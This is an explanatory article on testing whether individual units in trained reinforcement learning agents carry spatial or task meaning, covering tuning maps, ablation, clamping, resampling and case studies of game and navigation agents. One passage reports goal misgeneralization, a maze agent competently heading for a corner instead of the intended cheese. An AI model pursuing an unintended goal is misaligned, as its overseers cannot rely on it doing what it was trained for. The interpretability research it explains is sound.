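# Whether individual neurons in trained reinforcement learning agents carry spatial or task meaning

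## Agents, neurons and what it means for a neuron to carry meaning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing elements, called neurons or units, connected by weights that training adjusts. Researchers have found single units in trained agents that become active when the agent stands in a certain place, when an object lies at a certain spot, or when a certain event happens in a game. Whether such a unit should be called a place neuron or a goal neuron depends on what counts as a neuron and what it takes for a neuron to carry meaning, and the literature is imprecise about both.

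### How an agent learns to act

An agent works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current image of a game, and picks an action; the environment then changes and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the weights so that the reward summed over time goes up. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from time t as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

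where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts as 0.86 and one that lies 17 steps away as 0.84, so the shorter route wins.

Many agents output both a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action based on the observation, and a value, which estimates the return the agent can expect from its present situation. The primer *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pair as an actor and a critic. During training, the update makes an action more probable in similar situations if its return exceeds the critic's estimate, and less probable if its return falls short. After training, the policy alone determines what the agent does. A unit may therefore feed the value estimate and vary closely with the distance to the goal, yet have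 no effect on the agent's movements.

One example is the maze-solving agent studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the maze, chooses among five actions (four directions and staying put) and earns a reward of +10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. Its developers trained it for 200 million steps in 100,000 generated mazes. The training procedure doesn't label walls, corners or cheese, or assign any unit in the network to represent them. If a unit comes to track the cheese, it does so because this helped raise the reward, or as a by-product of something else that did.

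### Layers, and three things that go by the name of neuron

A unit's activation is a single number that the network computes for every input. The network multiplies the unit's inputs by learned weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Layers differ in where their units' inputs come from.

Each unit in a dense layer receives every activation from the previous layer through its own weights. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained agents to balance poles and swing up pendulums. Their policy network had two dense hidden layers, of 400 and 300 units.

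A convolutional layer, the usual choice for images, slides a small window of weights across the image and computes an activation at each position. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel, or feature map. Because every position uses the same weights, a channel responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs in the image. A layer has many channels, which respond to different patterns.

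A recurrent layer takes in its own activations from the previous step along with the new input, which gives the agent a memory. Agents with a restricted view need a memory because, as *Reinforcement Learning* points out, an image containing a door could come from many locations, each of which may call for a different action. A recurrent agent can carry forward a summary of what it has already passed, so its units are an obvious place to look for a running record of position. The maze agent doesn't need a memory because every image shows the whole maze.

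"Neuron" may mean a unit in a dense or recurrent layer, a single position in a convolutional map, or an entire channel. A layer about halfway through the maze agent's network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Silencing one position removes a single activation, while silencing a channel removes 256, and with them the channel's response to one kind of pattern across the whole image.

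*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image classifiers, distinguishes neurons from channels in its notation, with layer[x, y, z] for the neuron at position x, y of channel z and layer[:, :, z] for the whole channel. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) silenced single neurons in dense networks and whole feature maps (channels) in convolutional ones, but called both "units" for brevity. It is safer to use "unit" for a single number and "channel" for the grid, because a result about one does not carry over to the other.

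The difference matters most where the supposed meaning is spatial. Each position in a convolutional map corresponds to a location in the input by construction. In the maze agent, the 16 × 16 grid lies over a game board of 25 × 25 squares, so each position corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide, though it also takes in some of the surroundings. If the activation at a position rises when the cheese is in its patch, the response to cheese comes from training, but the link to that location comes from the architecture. Dense and recurrent units have no built-in location, so when one responds to a particular place, its selectivity for that place must also come from its learned weights.

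### From brain cells to units

The habit of asking what a single neuron stands for comes from neuroscience. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the field's standard method, receptive field analysis, as the search for the stimulus that makes a cell respond most. Hubel and Wiesel used it in 1959 to show that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in a particular part of the visual field. Cells further along the visual pathway respond to increasingly complex stimuli, up to concept cells, which respond to one object largely regardless of how it looks.

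In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Grid cells, discovered in a neighbouring region in 2005, fire at many places that together form a triangular lattice. Place cells have stood up well to further testing. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which the cells' tuning did not depend on any one sight, smell or sound, and others in which experimenters could work out the animal's position from the cells' combined activity.

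Barrett and colleagues note that neuroscientists focused on single, clearly tuned neurons partly because their recording equipment was limited, and that such neurons have since turned out to be relatively uncommon. Artificial networks don't have this limitation, since an experimenter can read every activation and weight and silence any unit. Meyes and colleagues therefore proposed studying agents the way neuroscientists study brains. For each unit in a layer, they correlated its activation with the agent's actions over a whole episode.

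### Three claims of rising strength

To say that a unit represents the cheese may mean no more than that its activation correlates with where the cheese is. Pohl and colleagues give this relation two measures. Let s be the variable and r the activation. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s, in bits, and the mutual information I(s; r) is the amount by which knowing one of the two reduces the uncertainty about the other. Then

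sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

and both run from 0 to 1. Suppose that the cheese lies in one of four rooms with equal probability, and that a unit is on exactly when it lies in the first. The uncertainty about the room is 2 bits. The unit carries 0.81 of them, so its sensitivity is 0.41, while its specificity is 1. This is as clean a detector of one room as anybody could ask for, and it still leaves most of the question of where the cheese is open. Locating a rat takes a population of place cells for the same reason.

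Correlations are easy to find, however. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts notions of representation into three levels. At the first level, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, as heart rate represents excitement. Every unit in a network without memory is a function of the current input, and among thousands of units some will correlate with almost any variable.

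Variables can also be correlated. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples, in an experiment where the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones do not. A response to redness looks like a response to ripeness unless the experiment includes ripe green apples. Similarly, the maze agent's training mazes always had the cheese within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so a unit that tracks the cheese and a unit that tracks that corner look much alike until someone moves the cheese.

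A stronger claim is that the agent's behaviour depends on the unit. Observation alone cannot establish this, so the experimenter has to intervene by silencing the unit (ablation), holding it at a chosen value (clamping) or giving it the activation it had on another input (resampling). Clear tuning does not guarantee that these interventions will change behaviour. Baker and colleagues stress that a system can contain task-relevant information that is easy to read out and still not use it.

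Morcos and colleagues measured how closely a unit's selectivity tracks its importance, meaning the harm done by silencing it. In a dense network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity for one digit and its importance was 0.095. Among the channels of a convolutional network that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. These were image classifiers, and selectivity for a class of images differs from tuning to a place, but the figures are reason enough not to infer importance from tuning in an agent without a test.

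An agent's dependence on a unit also doesn't show that the unit carries meaning. Later layers may rely on the unit because it adds a steady amount to their sums. Silencing it may then make the agent fail at everything, including finding the cheese, even though the unit held no information about cheese.

The strongest claim is that the agent uses the unit as a signal of the variable. This claim makes a much more specific prediction, that if the unit is given the activation it would have with the cheese somewhere else, the agent should head there. Pohl and colleagues cite two experiments of this form. In 1990 Salzman and colleagues stimulated monkey neurons that responded most strongly to a known direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. In 2020 Robinson and colleagues stimulated place cells tied to a rewarded location or to the starting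 position, and the animals behaved in a way that suited that place, though they were elsewhere. Damaging the same cells could have shown only that the animals needed them.

Baker and colleagues' third level, representation as actual use, includes both causal claims, but they warn that a causal role does not by itself determine the content of a representation. A region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the frog's strikes at prey. Scientists have known this for decades and still dispute what the activity represents. Using activity as a signal also makes error possible. If a unit is active as though cheese were present, and the agent walks to an empty square because of it, then the unit has misrepresented the maze. If the unit's activity were merely correlated with cheese, the same event would weaken the correlation but would not count as an error.

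Everyday scientific language conflates these claims. *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* (2019) observes that when neuroscientists say a neuron represents a stimulus, they also mean that it is important to behaviour, which the field's popular experiments do not show. The term "goal neuron" can create the same confusion about agents.

### Places, tasks and goals

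The variable can be spatial or related to the task. Spatial meaning concerns the agent's position, its heading, or the location of an object. Task meaning concerns what the agent is doing, such as the goal it is pursuing, an event like a lost ball, or its next move. Spatial variables are easier to test because the experimenter can read them off the environment and set them at will. An experimenter can't read a goal off the environment in the same way, and usually has to infer it from the agent's behaviour, which the goal is meant to explain. Pohl and colleagues note that representations of goals can occur independently of the state of the world, and they set such representations aside to keep the explanation of their framework simple.

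Spatial and task meaning are easily confused when the goal is an object with a location, such as the cheese. A unit that tracks the cheese might represent the cheese's location or the agent's current goal, and these can be told apart only when the agent has cheese in front of it and goes elsewhere. If the unit still tracks the cheese in those cases, it represents the cheese's location and not the current goal. Similarly, some place cells in the hippocampus fire at a position relative to the reward or to landmarks, while others fire at a fixed position in the room.

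The practical reason to ask whether neurons carry meaning is that an agent can appear to have learned the intended goal and then competently pursue a different one when circumstances change, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. Mini and colleagues tested the maze agent with cheese placed anywhere in the maze and collected 5,239 runs in which the route to the cheese diverged from the route to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71 percent of these runs and headed for the corner in many of the others. Watching it in the training mazes could hardly have revealed this, because there the cheese and the corner were in the same direction.

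If a unit represented the current goal, an engineer could use it to see which way the agent was about to go, and perhaps to redirect the agent without retraining. This requires the agent to use the unit as a signal of its goal. A unit that only correlated with the cheese during training would give correct readings in the training mazes, where they aren't needed, but could give wrong ones in other mazes.

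## How researchers test what a unit means

To tell whether an agent uses a unit as a signal or the unit merely correlates with something, researchers usually first map the unit's activation and then ablate, clamp or resample it. Any of these tests can mislead when used alone, and the errors are easiest to see in an agent small enough to analyze by hand.

### A toy agent

The agent's goal g is −1 when the reward lies to the left and +1 when it lies to the right. The agent has four hidden units:

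h1 = h2 = h3 = ReLU(g)

h4 = ReLU(g − 2)

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The units h1, h2 and h3 are therefore 1 when the goal is right and 0 when it is left, while h4 is always 0 in normal play. The output layer adds up the units with fixed weights to give a score for going right, the logit, and turns it into a probability:

logit = 6(h1 + h2) + 0·h3 + 1·h4 − 3

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

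When the goal is on the right, the logit is 9 and P(right) is 0.9999. When the goal is on the left, the logit is −3 and P(right) is 0.047. According to the formula, h1 and h2 carry the goal to the action, h3 is a copy that has no effect, and h4 plays no part. In a trained agent with thousands of units, an experimenter has to use tests to find this out.

### Activation maps and tuning scores

Researchers can map a unit by recording its activity, without altering the network. In *Navigation task and action space*, a study of simulated agents that navigate an arena, the researchers divided the arena into a 25 × 25 grid, recorded every unit in the layer before action selection at each grid point, and smoothed the resulting maps. They repeated this for six head directions, which distinguishes a response to a place from a response to the view in one direction. They defined a unit's field as the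 area around its peak where activation was at least 15 percent of the peak. They counted the unit as a place cell if its field covered less than half of the arena and the field's centre moved by no more than 5 percent of the arena's size when the head direction changed. A unit active over two-fifths of the arena can meet these criteria, so the number of place cells in an agent depends partly on the thresholds the researchers choose.

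Researchers can't tell from a single environment whether a unit responds to a place, to the objects there, or to both, because in each case it could look like a place cell. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* compared the activity maps of an agent's recurrent units across environments with different landmark positions. Of these units, 22.9 percent responded in the same region wherever the landmarks were, 6.4 percent responded next to a landmark wherever it stood, and 65.8 percent responded to a mixture of the two.

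A tuning score condenses the map into a number, such as the mutual information between the unit and the variable. For events that either happen or don't, the score can be an overlap measure such as the Jaccard index. If left and right goals are equally common in the toy agent, h1, h2 and h3 each carry the full 1 bit about the goal, and h4 carries none. Ranking units by tuning therefore ties h3, which does nothing, with h1.

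High tuning shows that a unit's activation contains information about the variable in the conditions sampled. It is not evidence that the behaviour fails without the unit, or that changing the unit is enough to produce the behaviour. Low tuning is weak evidence that the agent lacks the variable, since the agent may encode it in a combination of units, none of which is clearly tuned by itself. A linear probe, a simple model trained to read the variable from many activations at once, may find it.

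The main control is an untrained network with the same architecture. An agent's observations depend on its position, so even a network with random weights produces activations that vary with position, and some units will respond mainly in one small area. A count of these place-like units in a trained agent is therefore weak evidence about learning unless the experimenter also counts them in the untrained network, using the same criteria.

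### Ablation

Ablation tests whether an agent needs a unit. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the unit to 0. When the goal is on the right, zeroing h1 lowers the logit from 9 to 3 and P(right) from 0.9999 to 0.953. Zeroing h2 gives the same result. In either case, an experimenter counting successful episodes would see the success rate fall by less than five percentage points and could easily conclude that the unit hardly matters. Zeroing both units lowers P(right) to 0.047, and the agent then tends to go left whatever its goal.

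Redundant units are common in trained networks, and redundancy can hide a unit's contribution when researchers silence it alone. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, silenced units in a small classifier of handwritten digits and found that silencing a pair together did more damage than the sum of silencing each one separately. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing neuron 0 alone barely changed the score, but that neuron ranked first by Shapley value, which averages a neuron's contribution over many combinations of silenced neurons.

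Removing h1 from the toy agent cuts the difference between the logits for the two goals from 12 to 6, so the unit supplies half of the agent's sensitivity to its goal. The probability barely changes, partly because it was already close to 1. Experimenters who record logits as well as success rates will notice redundant units that they would miss with success rates alone.

The replacement value also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network. Suppose the −3 in the toy agent's formula came from a fifth unit that is always 1 and has an outgoing weight of −3. When the goal is on the left, setting this unit to zero raises P(right) from 0.047 to 0.5, so the agent depends on the unit even though its constant value carries no information.

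Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over many inputs. It leaves the constant unit at 1, so it correctly shows no effect there, but it can also set a unit to a value the unit never takes. If the two goals are equally common, for example, it sets h1 to 0.5. Mean-ablating both h1 and h2 gives a P(right) of 0.953 whatever the goal. The agent no longer distinguishes left from right, but it would seem almost unharmed in a test that included only episodes with the goal on the right, so the experimenter has to score it on both goals.

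Another option is optimal ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with the constant that harms the network's performance least. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the choices that define an ablation experiment, including the type of component, the replacement value, the set of components and whether the change destroys a signal or restores it. A claim that a unit is necessary is incomplete unless it states these choices.

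Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, turn necessity and sufficiency into scores. For a set S of units, with performance averaged over many inputs,

necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated) / (performance of the intact network)

sufficiency = (performance with everything except S ablated) / (performance of the intact network)

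When the goal is on the right and hidden units are ablated by setting them to zero, h1 has a necessity of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.95. The pair h1 and h2 has a necessity of 0.95. Hardly any single unit in a large agent could meet this standard of sufficiency, because it would have to sustain the agent's behaviour with all the other units silenced. Work on single units therefore usually tests a weaker kind of sufficiency, in which the experimenter changes one unit while the rest of the network keeps running.

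Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every ablation with an ablation of the same number of random components. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses this control. The researchers selected between 53 and 92 neurons of a language model for their use in telling AI-written text from human text, and replaced their activations with their averages. This lowered the accuracy of a classifier that read all 9,216 neurons by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, while replacing random sets of the same size lowered it by 0.00 to 0.06 points. The selected neurons carried information about who wrote the text, as did thousands of others.

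An experimenter also needs to know what score to expect from an agent that makes no use of training. Fakhar and Hilgetag's intact network scored 337 on average, and a player choosing random actions scored 148. The network scored 175 when they fed it noise instead of the game, and 129 when they shuffled its connection weights. These baselines show that an ablated network scoring about 150 has lost nearly everything it learned, which the size of the drop alone would not show. Testing other behaviours also helps to check that the damage is specific to the one being studied.

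### Clamping

Clamping tests sufficiency in the weaker sense. With the goal on the left, holding h1 at 1 raises the logit from −3 to 3 and P(right) from 0.047 to 0.953, so h1 can reverse the agent's choice by itself even though it looked dispensable under ablation. Each of the two units adds 6 to the logit, which is −3 when both are off, so either unit alone is enough to make the agent favour right. Ablating one unit therefore doesn't reveal this effect while the other is still active.

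The opposite can happen as well. Suppose that the output layer multiplied the two units:

logit = 12·h1·h2 − 3

In normal play, this agent behaves exactly like the first one, and its units have the same maps. But when the goal is on the right, zeroing h1 now lowers P(right) to 0.047. When the goal is on the left, clamping h1 to 1 has no effect because h2 is still 0. Each unit is necessary but not sufficient, so an experimenter who only clamped units to 1, one at a time, would have dismissed both.

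Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examined this blind spot in general, for pairs of components where A feeds into B. Changing A makes B recompute from the new value, while changing B leaves A at its normal value. Neither experiment gives A a new value while B has a value other than the one A would produce, so an effect that arises only in such states can go unnoticed. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they changed both components at once.

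The blind spot may not be serious in practice. In a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues changed an upstream component and measured how much this changed the effect of a downstream one. In the median run, the effect shifted by only 2.62 percent of its typical size.

Clamping h3 in the toy agent has no effect at any value, even though h3 is perfectly tuned, so tuning alone does not show that a unit affects the agent's choices. Clamping h4 gives a false positive. When the goal is on the left, setting h4 to 10 raises the logit to 7 and P(right) to 0.999, a stronger effect than that of h1. The output layer responds to h4, but the agent never uses this connection because h4 carries no signal unless it is clamped.

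If clamping a unit (holding its activation at a chosen value) produces a behaviour, that is evidence that the unit can cause the behaviour in the situations tested. To support a claim about what the unit normally does, the value should lie within the unit's range in normal play, and the behaviour should change with the value as the map of the unit's activity predicts. As a control, the experimenter can clamp randomly chosen units to equally extreme values. If many of them produce the same behaviour, the agent is easily disturbed and the result is not evidence that the chosen unit has a special role.

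Researchers should also choose the activation value before the main test. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the maze agent to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on a single maze, so its success in that maze is weaker evidence than its success in others.

If clamping a unit (fixing its activation at a chosen value) does not change the agent's behaviour as expected, the unit may have no influence on that behaviour. But the value may also have been too small, a second unit may have needed clamping too, or the agent may already have been doing what the clamp was meant to produce.

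### Resampling

To resample a unit, the experimenter runs the agent on a donor input, stores the unit's activation, and inserts it while the agent processes the input of interest. Many researchers call this activation patching. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, describes the method as probably the most principled form of ablation, because every inserted activation is one the model produced naturally.

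Resampling over many donors averages the effects of their values, whereas mean ablation measures the effect of their average value, so the two can give different results. When the goal is on the right, mean ablation of h1 gives a P(right) of 0.998, while resampling from left and right donors in equal numbers gives 0.976.

The table lists P(right) in the toy agent under each test. The donor in the last column is a run with the goal right.

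| Units changed | Tuned to the goal? | Goal right, units set to 0 | Goal left, units set to 1 | Goal left, units resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9999 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| h1 | Yes | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| h1 and h2 | Yes | 0.047 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| h3 | Yes | 0.9999 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| h4 | No | 0.9999 | 0.119 | 0.047 |

Resampling resolves the case of h4. Since h4 is 0 on every donor, resampling never inserts an unusual value. But resampling in only one direction still has the redundancy problem. Inserting h1 from a left run while the goal is right amounts to zeroing it, and the agent still goes right with a probability of 0.953.

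Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved how the two tests differ when the contributions of components simply add up, as they do in the toy agent. If a unit has outgoing weight w, the logit changes by

w × (donor activation − present activation) under resampling

−w × (present activation) under zero ablation

Resampling thus measures the difference in a unit's level between two situations, while ablation measures its level in one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is small. Khemais constructed cases in which resampling any single component reverses the decision but ablating any single component does not, and h1 and h2 are such a case when the goal is on the left. The constant unit with weight −3 shows the opposite pattern. Its level is nonzero but the same in both situations, so it looks important under ablation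 but not under resampling. The difference between situations is the relevant quantity for determining whether a unit signals the goal.

A positive result still needs a control, because two inputs usually differ in more than one respect. Mini and colleagues took eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese and replaced their activations with activations from other mazes. The agent's most probable action at the decisive junction changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The difference is evidence that the channels affect behaviour through the location of the cheese, but the 11 percent suggests that they also affect it in some other way. Without the same-location comparison, the researchers might have attributed the whole 40 percent to the cheese.

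Such percentages hold only for the inputs and interventions that the experimenter sampled, a point that Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes precise. To estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within ε, with an error probability of δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent trials. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, this comes to 738. Mini and colleagues used 200 mazes. If each counts as one independent trial, the margin is just under 10 points, and the ranges around 40 and 11 percent do not overlap. The formula assumes that the experimenter chose the number of trials in advance. It gives no such guarantee to someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good.

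### Activations that never occur in normal play

Clamping h4 to 10 puts the toy agent in a state that normal play never produces. Setting h1 to 1 when the goal is on the left does too, though less obviously. The value 1 is ordinary for h1, but h1 and h2 are always equal in normal play, so h1 is never 1 while h2 is 0. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states divergent and examines when they undermine an experiment's conclusions.

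Divergence from natural activations is provably hard to avoid when researchers change units separately. Suppose that two units' natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking one coordinate from one natural point and the other from a second can produce a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. In general, such swaps always stay within the natural set only if every value of one unit can occur with every value of the others. Redundant units vary together, so this condition fails for the units that single ablations miss.

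Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move language models' activations from natural ones: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites them as a few active components), and swapping directions found by training. Divergence was above the natural baseline for all three.

Divergence is harmless if the rest of the network ignores it. If W is the matrix of outgoing weights, h the activations and v the unnatural part of the change, then Wv = 0 implies

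W(h + v) = Wh

and later layers receive the same input as before. When an experimenter resamples h1 and h2 in the toy agent but leaves h3 at 0, the three units disagree as they never do in play, but h3 has no outgoing weight and the result stands. The network may also ignore some differences in size. If later layers respond only to whether an activation is positive or negative, an unusual combination with the right signs produces the usual behaviour.

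Changing a network's activations to test what they mean can mislead when the change activates what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a small network with three ReLU units sorts inputs into classes A and B. To turn a B into an A, they use a standard method, adding the average difference between the two classes' activations. For one of the two B inputs, the classification changes to A, but only because the third unit turns on, which it never does for natural inputs of either class. The experiment therefore produces the expected answer without showing how the network normally recognises an A. When they move the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, the effect disappears.

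According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, one unstated premise of activation patching is that the network has no dormant circuits.

An intervention that seems harmless in one context can also change behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues added an input representing context to their network. When the context value is below 0.75, the altered activations lead to class A, as intended. When it is between 0.75 and 1, the same alteration leads to a third class, C, although a context value in that range would not produce C without the alteration. No finite set of tests can rule out such effects, so Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report divergence and repeat interventions in different contexts.

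The counterfactual latent loss is a way to keep trained interventions from producing activation vectors unlike natural ones. Suppose an intervention is meant to produce a vector that encodes "goal right". The researcher averages natural activation vectors that encode it, then adds a training penalty that grows with the distance and the angle between the altered vector and this average. In an experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version of the loss aimed only at the relevant directions cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions also transferred better to classes not used in training.

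Clamping one unit to a fixed value involves no training, so this remedy doesn't apply to it directly. The experimenter can instead choose a value the unit takes in normal play, change correlated units together, and check whether any units turn on that never do so in normal play. Grant and colleagues also suggest this last check, which would catch h4. They acknowledge that reducing divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

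In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on all test prompts, so the researchers knew which interventions succeeded only because of them. The distance between the altered activations and their nearest natural neighbours was a poor guide to which interventions these were. In a task about pronouns, interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine interventions did.

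A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen held the later neurons within the ranges those neurons take in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision remained. For pathways that drove single neurons outside their normal range, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, which suggests that such hidden pathways are rare in practice. The exception was one of the four models, in which about 30 percent of the successes in one grammar task relied on such neurons when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that normally carry the signal. The test also rarely detects unusual combinations of normal values, such as h1 at 1 with h2 at 0. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that worked through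 such combinations, the test detected at most 2.6 percent of the false successes.

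## Neurons matched to game events and rules

Games are convenient for studying whether units have task meaning because the game program keeps an exact record of events, such as who holds the flag or which card the dealer shows. Researchers can compare that record with each unit's activation to look for matches. They did this in three studies of trained agents, two on recurrent units and one on units in a dense layer. The matches range from striking to nearly meaningless, and none of the three teams silenced or clamped the units they identified.

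### A unit for the flag carrier

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the flag from the other's base and carry it home, and a carrier drops the flag when an opponent tags them. Each agent receives only the image on its own screen and the points it scores. Its recurrent network has one layer that updates at every step and another that updates more slowly.

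The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. They took the answers from the game engine and used linear probes to predict each one from all the recurrent units together. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same probe scored 0.70 on a simpler agent trained against copies of itself.

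To test single units, the researchers used a decision tree with one split, which picks the unit and threshold that best separate the "yes" steps from the "no" steps. They ran it on 450,000 steps from 100 games. They called a unit distinctly selective if its split was right on more than 97 percent of steps. The main agent had four such units and the simpler agent had two. One of the four was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training games, this information was still spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games a single unit represented it.

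Accuracy can mislead when an event is rare. If a teammate held the flag in only 2 percent of steps, a split that always gave "no" would be right 98 percent of the time, so any unit would pass. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores for how well a description fits a unit. Accuracy failed both of their basic checks because it often barely changed when they deleted half of the correct labels or added as many wrong ones. The teammate unit probably isn't a false match of this kind. The trained agents captured 16 more flags per five-minute game than teams of two humans, so somebody must be carrying a flag for a good part of each game. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted the activations of selective units separately for steps with and without the event, a comparison that the event's frequency can't distort.

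It is less clear what the unit responds to. The screen displays the status of the flags, so a unit could track the carrier from the display alone. For a similar unit, active when an opponent held the flag, the researchers measured which pixels most affected its activation. At first these were the pixels showing the flag carrier, then two steps later those showing both opponents, and two steps after that, when a tag had sent the flag back, those of the on-screen display. In that episode at least, the unit drew on several cues, as a concept cell would.

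These results show what activates the unit, but not how it affects the agent's behaviour, because the researchers did not silence the unit or clamp its activity. The unit's label gives little indication of that effect. Midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, which is an obvious use for such a signal, but they had mostly stopped doing this by the end. An experimenter could test the effect by holding the unit at its active value while nobody carries the flag, and counting how often the agent switches to whatever it normally does when its teammate has it.

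### Collisions in a blind agent

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied collisions, which their agents could not sense directly. The agents had to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses without vision, using only a sensor that gave their position and heading relative to the start. They reached the goal in 95 percent of episodes in unfamiliar houses, and spent most of their time close to a wall. In principle, they could infer a collision from the change in their position, since a forward step normally covers 0.25 metres and a blocked one covers less.

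The agent's memory is a recurrent network with three layers of 512 units, each storing two values, for a total of 3,072. A linear probe on all of these values identified with 98 percent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. The researchers then retrained the probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and kept the ten values with the largest weights. Using only these ten gave 96 percent accuracy, and the paper calls them collision-detection neurons.

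But the probe uses all ten values together, so the result doesn't show that any one of them detects collisions. When the researchers plotted the values from many steps, the points formed four clusters, one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves and two for turns. Turning on the spot should rarely cause a collision, so part of the probe's accuracy may come from the last action, which is one of the network's inputs. The researchers compare the probe's 98 percent accuracy with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Always choosing the more common answer would be a tougher baseline, because it would score above 50 percent unless exactly half of the steps were collisions.

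An agent that follows walls without seeing them must be using something like a collision signal, but it may not be using these ten values. The researchers could have tested this by overwriting the ten values with those from an unobstructed step when the agent hit a wall. If the agent relied on them, it should then keep pushing forward.

They intervened on the whole memory instead, copying it from one agent at the end of an episode into a second agent that they had trained to use such memories. On a score that combines success with how short the route is, the second agent reached 85 percent and the first 63 percent. Memories from an untrained network gave no advantage over an empty memory. The trained agent's memory therefore contains usable information about the house, but because all 3,072 values changed together, the result does not show whether any single unit carries that information.

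### Matching units to logical formulas

Jaderberg and colleagues could only find units that matched questions they had chosen in advance. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) used a search procedure to build the questions from simple parts. The idea came from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which applied it to networks that classify images and pairs of sentences. Jiang and colleagues applied it to agents for Blackjack and for Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. In the versions described here, the network estimates the return for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The units studied are in the second hidden layer, a dense layer of 64 units that feeds directly into the estimates.

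The simple parts, called atomic concepts, are yes-or-no functions of the game state. Blackjack has one for each possible total of the player's cards, one for each card the dealer can show, and one each for having and not having a usable ace (an ace that can count as 11). In Lunar Lander, most check whether a value is in an interval, such as a horizontal position between 0 and 0.25, and two check whether each leg touches the ground.

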